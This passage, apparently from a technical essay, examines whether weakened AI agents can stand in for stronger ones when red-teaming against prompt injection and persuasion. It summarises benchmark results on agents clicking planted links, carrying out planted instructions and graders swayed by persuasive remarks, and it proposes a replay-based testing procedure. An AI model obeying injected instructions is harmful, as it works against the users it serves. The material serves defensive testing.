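The pattern also appears between Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the two models in the earlier example of a handicap. At most 10% of the attacks that broke Haiku also worked on Opus, while at least 44% of those that broke Opus also worked on Haiku. A tester who collected Haiku's failures would therefore find many that Opus doesn't have.

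These figures may exaggerate how well attacks carry over from strong models. Participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on another, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Most of the models also ran with their reasoning switched off.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of adaptation by running the same 630 combinations of task and attack on six models. The agents worked on copies of popular websites, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted link or button. Attacks that worked on GPT-5, the most robust model, worked on the other five 82.5% of the time on average. For attacks that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the least robust, the average was 39.1%.

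Part of that difference arises because far more attacks worked on DeepSeek-R1 (273) than on GPT-5 (80). The published percentages imply that 71 worked on both, which is 89% of GPT-5's failures but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. These two percentages would differ even if the models' failures were unrelated, but then only about 35 attacks would have worked on both. The actual overlap is twice that, so the models do share weaknesses.

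Two percentages therefore describe how well a weaker model stands in for a stronger one. Here they are for the five models that could stand in for GPT-5.

| Stand-in | Share of GPT-5's failures that the stand-in also has | Share of the stand-in's failures that GPT-5 also has |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 90% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 26% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 33% |
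| Llama 4 Maverick | 74% | 57% |

The first column is fairly reassuring, since each stand-in would reveal about three quarters or more of GPT-5's failures. The second column is worrying, because a tester who picked 20 of DeepSeek-R1's failures at random would find only about five that GPT-5 shares.

The other 15 would waste the tester's time and could also hide weaknesses that matter. If the weakened purchasing agent misreads a quote and accepts it, the bargaining ends before the seller reaches the argument that might have worked on the full-strength agent. A firm that fixes the most common failures first could also spend its whole budget on ones that its real agent doesn't have.

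Weaknesses probably carry over better when the handicap is smaller. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was closest to GPT-5 in ability, completing 83% of ordinary tasks to GPT-5's 89%, and it did well in both columns. Similarly, of the attacks taken from other models in the competition, only those that had broken Sonnet 4.5, a slightly smaller model from the same family, worked on Opus 4.5 more than 10% of the time. Six models from five developers are a small sample, though, and they differ in training as well as ability.

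A stand-in that is too weak can hide a stronger agent's weaknesses. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of ordinary tasks, yet attacks hijacked it just 17% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-5. About a quarter of the attacks that worked on GPT-5 failed on Llama. Llama may often have failed before it could click on anything, much as one small model in Magentic Marketplace looked safe because it hardly ever bought anything. Tests on a weakened agent that can't do its ordinary job will miss failures that the full-strength agent has, so testers should check that it still can.

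### How failure rates change with capability

Several studies allow comparisons between larger and smaller models of the same family. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models computing tasks, such as fixing a program, that contained planted instructions meant to redirect the agent. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models decide which documents best answered a question when one of them contained an attack. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 on artificial injections.

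| Models, in order of size | Task | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 | Public competition | 1.3%, 1.0%, 0.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | INFUSE | 29.9%, 22.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 27B | INFUSE | 18.7%, 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, 32B | INFUSE | 20.9%, 25.7% |
| GPT-5 Nano, GPT-5 | INFUSE | 8.4%, 26.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | Choosing between two documents | 4%, 38%, 92%, 71% |
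| Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 8B, 14B, 32B | Choosing between two documents | 75%, 3%, 8%, 98%, 95% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B | Artificial injections | 32%, 38%, 37%, 47%, 43% |

Because the tasks differ, only the direction of change within each row can be compared, not the rates. That direction differs even between model families that did the same task. In INFUSE, the larger Llama and Gemma models were safer than the smaller ones, while the larger Qwen2.5 and GPT-5 models were less safe.

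**Weaknesses that shrink.** A more capable agent may notice that an instruction doesn't come from its principal. That could explain the Claude results, but so could training. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Anthropic, 2022) provides evidence for training. In that study, people attacked models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Among models trained with human feedback to be helpful and harmless, larger ones were harder to attack. Size made little difference for models without that training, including those only prompted to behave well.

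Those models are long out of date, but the competition results, like the robust early Llama models, suggest that training matters more than capability. Across the 13 models, scores on GPQA Diamond correlated only weakly with attack success (−0.31, which could be chance). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on that test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. So if a stronger model fails less often than a weaker one, the tester can't assume that capability is the reason unless the two had similar safety training.

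Some weaknesses grow as agents become more capable, because some attacks work only on an agent that can understand them and act on them. The document rankers are the clearest example, and their task resembles that of a purchasing agent comparing quotes. In the setting shown in the table, attacks almost never changed Gemma 3 1B's choice, but it was also a very poor ranker. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, it scored 0.23, compared with 0.51 for an ordinary keyword search, so attacks had little room to lower its score. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.72 without attacks and an average of 0.16 with them.

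The Qwen3 results should worry a tester more. An attack that worked on the 14-billion-parameter model 98% of the time worked on the 8-billion one only 8% of the time. A tester who used the smaller model as a weakened version of the larger one would conclude that the attack rarely works, when it almost always works on the larger model. The table shows only one type of attack and one way of ranking. The trend was less extreme in others, but larger models were more vulnerable in most of them.

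GPT-5's result in INFUSE probably has a similar explanation. The model often treated the planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out along with the user's task. It completed the user's task in 94% of the attacked runs, compared with 63% for GPT-5 Nano.

Evidence on persuasion is more mixed. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trick the Grader?*, had 14 models mark incorrect maths solutions with and without a persuasive remark unrelated to the maths. Persuasion raised the marks given by Llama 3.1 70B in more cases than those given by the 8B version. But in Qwen2.5 the larger model was swayed less often, giving higher marks in 30 of 42 cases for the 72B version and 40 of 42 for the 14B. These counts include any increase, however small. The study also describes GPT-4o both as its most robust model and as easier to sway than GPT-4o mini, so it doesn't settle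 the question for OpenAI's models.

The evidence that some weaknesses peak in mid-sized models is thin, though the idea is plausible. A small model may not follow a manipulative argument, a medium one may follow it and believe it, and a large one may see through it. In the study by Yu and colleagues, attack success in Qwen2.5 peaked at 47.0% for the 7-billion-parameter model and fell to 42.5% for the 14-billion one. With 480 prompts per model, a difference that small could easily be chance. The researchers had also compressed the largest model to 4 bits, which may have affected its result. The INFUSE results for the same family rise again between 14 and 32 billion parameters.

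Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, found a larger difference in the older Qwen 1.5 family. One model argued for a disputed statement, and Roy measured how far another model's stated beliefs moved, on a scale where 0 means no change. The 1.8-billion-parameter model's beliefs moved by only 0.03 to 0.05, whichever model was arguing. When models argued with copies of themselves, the 7-billion model's beliefs moved by 0.14 and the 14-billion model's by 0.01. However, the measure ignores the direction of the change, so a model that gave erratic answers after reading the argument would look persuaded.

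If a weakness peaks at intermediate capability, weakening the agent slightly could make it much easier to exploit, and weakening it further could make it look safe again. A tester who compared only two capability levels would see either a rise or a fall and could not tell that the trend reverses.

### Sorting the failures

These results don't make the method useless, because the full-strength agent already exists. Whenever the weakened agent fails, the tester can put the full-strength agent in the same situation and see what it does. The procedure has four steps:

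1. Save the situation just before the failure, including the order, the agent's instructions and every message so far.
2. Replay it on the weakened agent many times to measure how often the failure happens.
3. Replay it on each rung of the model ladder, up to the full-strength agent.
4. If the full-strength agent no longer fails, make the situation harder and try again.

Saving the situation matters because two live negotiations soon diverge, and the full-strength agent might never receive the message that made the weakened one fail. The competition similarly began each scenario with a fixed conversation and had the agent take only the next turn. Testing a single turn misses failures that build up over several messages. To find those, the tester should let the seller's agent continue from the saved point.

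Replaying each situation several times matters because some failures are flukes. In the competition, many attacks did not work again on the model they had first broken. If the full-strength agent fails in a given situation half the time, one replay has a 50% chance of missing the problem, and five replays have a 3% chance. If it fails 5% of the time, five replays have a 77% chance of missing the problem, and the tester needs 59 replays to reduce that chance to 5%.

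The agent's software has to stay the same when the model changes. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 successful attacks and replayed them against the same model in a different harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. Only 22.4% still worked. Some of the others might also have failed on a second try in the original harness, but a tester who changed the model and the harness together could easily credit the model with an improvement that came from the software.

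### Why the harder version matters

Stopping after the third step and discarding every failure that the full-strength agent avoids could remove the failures the test was meant to find. A trick that fools only the weakened agent today may have a more sophisticated version that would fool the full-strength agent later.

Suppose the weakened agent overlooks a fee that the seller mentions in one document and defines in another, but the full-strength agent finds it. The tester then spreads the same information over a long contract with several amendments. If the full-strength agent now misses the fee too, the two agents share a weakness, and a more capable seller could exploit it by writing a more complicated contract. If the full-strength agent keeps finding the fee however long the contract gets, the weakness probably belongs only to the weakened agent.

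The harder version must still have a correct answer that a careful reader could find, since any agent would fail an impossible task. The tester can ask a frontier model to write it and a person to check it. If no current model or person can write a version that defeats the full-strength agent, that is reassuring for now, but a future seller might still write one.

Here is how the results might look for four failures, with 100 replays for each percentage. The numbers are invented.

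| Failure | Weakened agent | Middle rung | Full-strength agent | Full-strength agent, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confuses the price per chair with the price per box | 40% | 15% | 1% | 1% |
| Overlooks a fee defined in another document | 36% | 14% | 2% | 22% |
| Reveals its spending limit when asked | 30% | 29% | 31% | Not needed |
| Accepts a false technical reason for a higher price | 3% | 12% | 27% | Not needed |

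The first failure accounts for many of the weakened agent's losses, but the tester can leave it out of the forecast because the full-strength agent hardly ever makes that mistake, even when the quote is more confusing.

The overlooked fee should stay in. Its rate falls as steeply as the first failure's, and only the last column distinguishes them. An emulated gap can reveal this kind of weakness before any real seller can exploit it.

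All three agents reveal the limit about equally often, so the handicap isn't the cause. The firm should fix this before preparing for next year's sellers, for example by keeping the limit in its payment software instead of the agent's instructions.

The last failure is the most dangerous for the method because a tester might miss it. The weakened agent rarely accepts the technical explanation, perhaps because it doesn't understand it. The tester found the failure here only because the agent accepted the explanation a few times in a large number of bargains.

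To find such failures reliably, the tester has to look for them in the full-strength agent. This takes many attempts. Participants in the competition made about 12,000 on Opus 4.5 and succeeded about once in 200. A specialist seller that practises against the full-strength agent could do some of this searching automatically. The tester can then replay whatever it finds on the weakened agent. If the weakened agent also fails in 90% of those situations, as Claude Sonnet 3.7 did with the attacks that worked on GPT-5, it is a reasonable stand-in. If it fails in only 30%, the firm shouldn't rely on it, even if the curve of its losses looks smooth.

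Filling the table takes 1,400 replays, but they use fairly little compute because most are a single turn, whereas a bargain can run to dozens. For a rate near 30%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way, which is small enough to distinguish the four patterns.

### Which trends support a forecast

The firm can measure directly how its full-strength agent performs against today's sellers, but it needs a trend to predict what happens as sellers improve. To find that trend, the tester should take one failure at a time and run the agent at each rung of the ladder against sellers of several strengths.

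The best case is a failure that the full-strength agent shares, at least in the harder version, and that becomes more common at about the same rate on every rung as the seller's lead grows. Suppose a ten-point increase in the seller's lead raises the share of overlooked fees by about 12 percentage points for the weakened agent and 11 for the middle rung. The tester could then reasonably expect a similar rise for the full-strength agent. If the rises were 12 and 3 points instead, the tester would have no good basis for choosing a figure for the full-strength agent.

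When a weakness grows with the agent's capability, tests on the weakened agent will give too low a rate, so the firm should start from the rate it measures in the full-strength agent and treat that as a minimum for better sellers. It should also measure the rate again before upgrading, because a newer model might resist the seller's arithmetic tricks completely and still be more likely to accept a clever argument.

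Irregular trends shouldn't be used in a forecast. A tester who had measured only the three smallest Qwen3 rankers would have seen success rates of 75%, 3% and 8%, and would have had no reason to expect 98% for the next size up. Testers can check a trend by fitting it without the full-strength agent, then comparing the prediction with that agent's result. This requires at least three weaker models with similar safety training, which many model families don't have. Without them, the tester can still report which failures the weak and full-strength agents share, but should not fit a trend to them.
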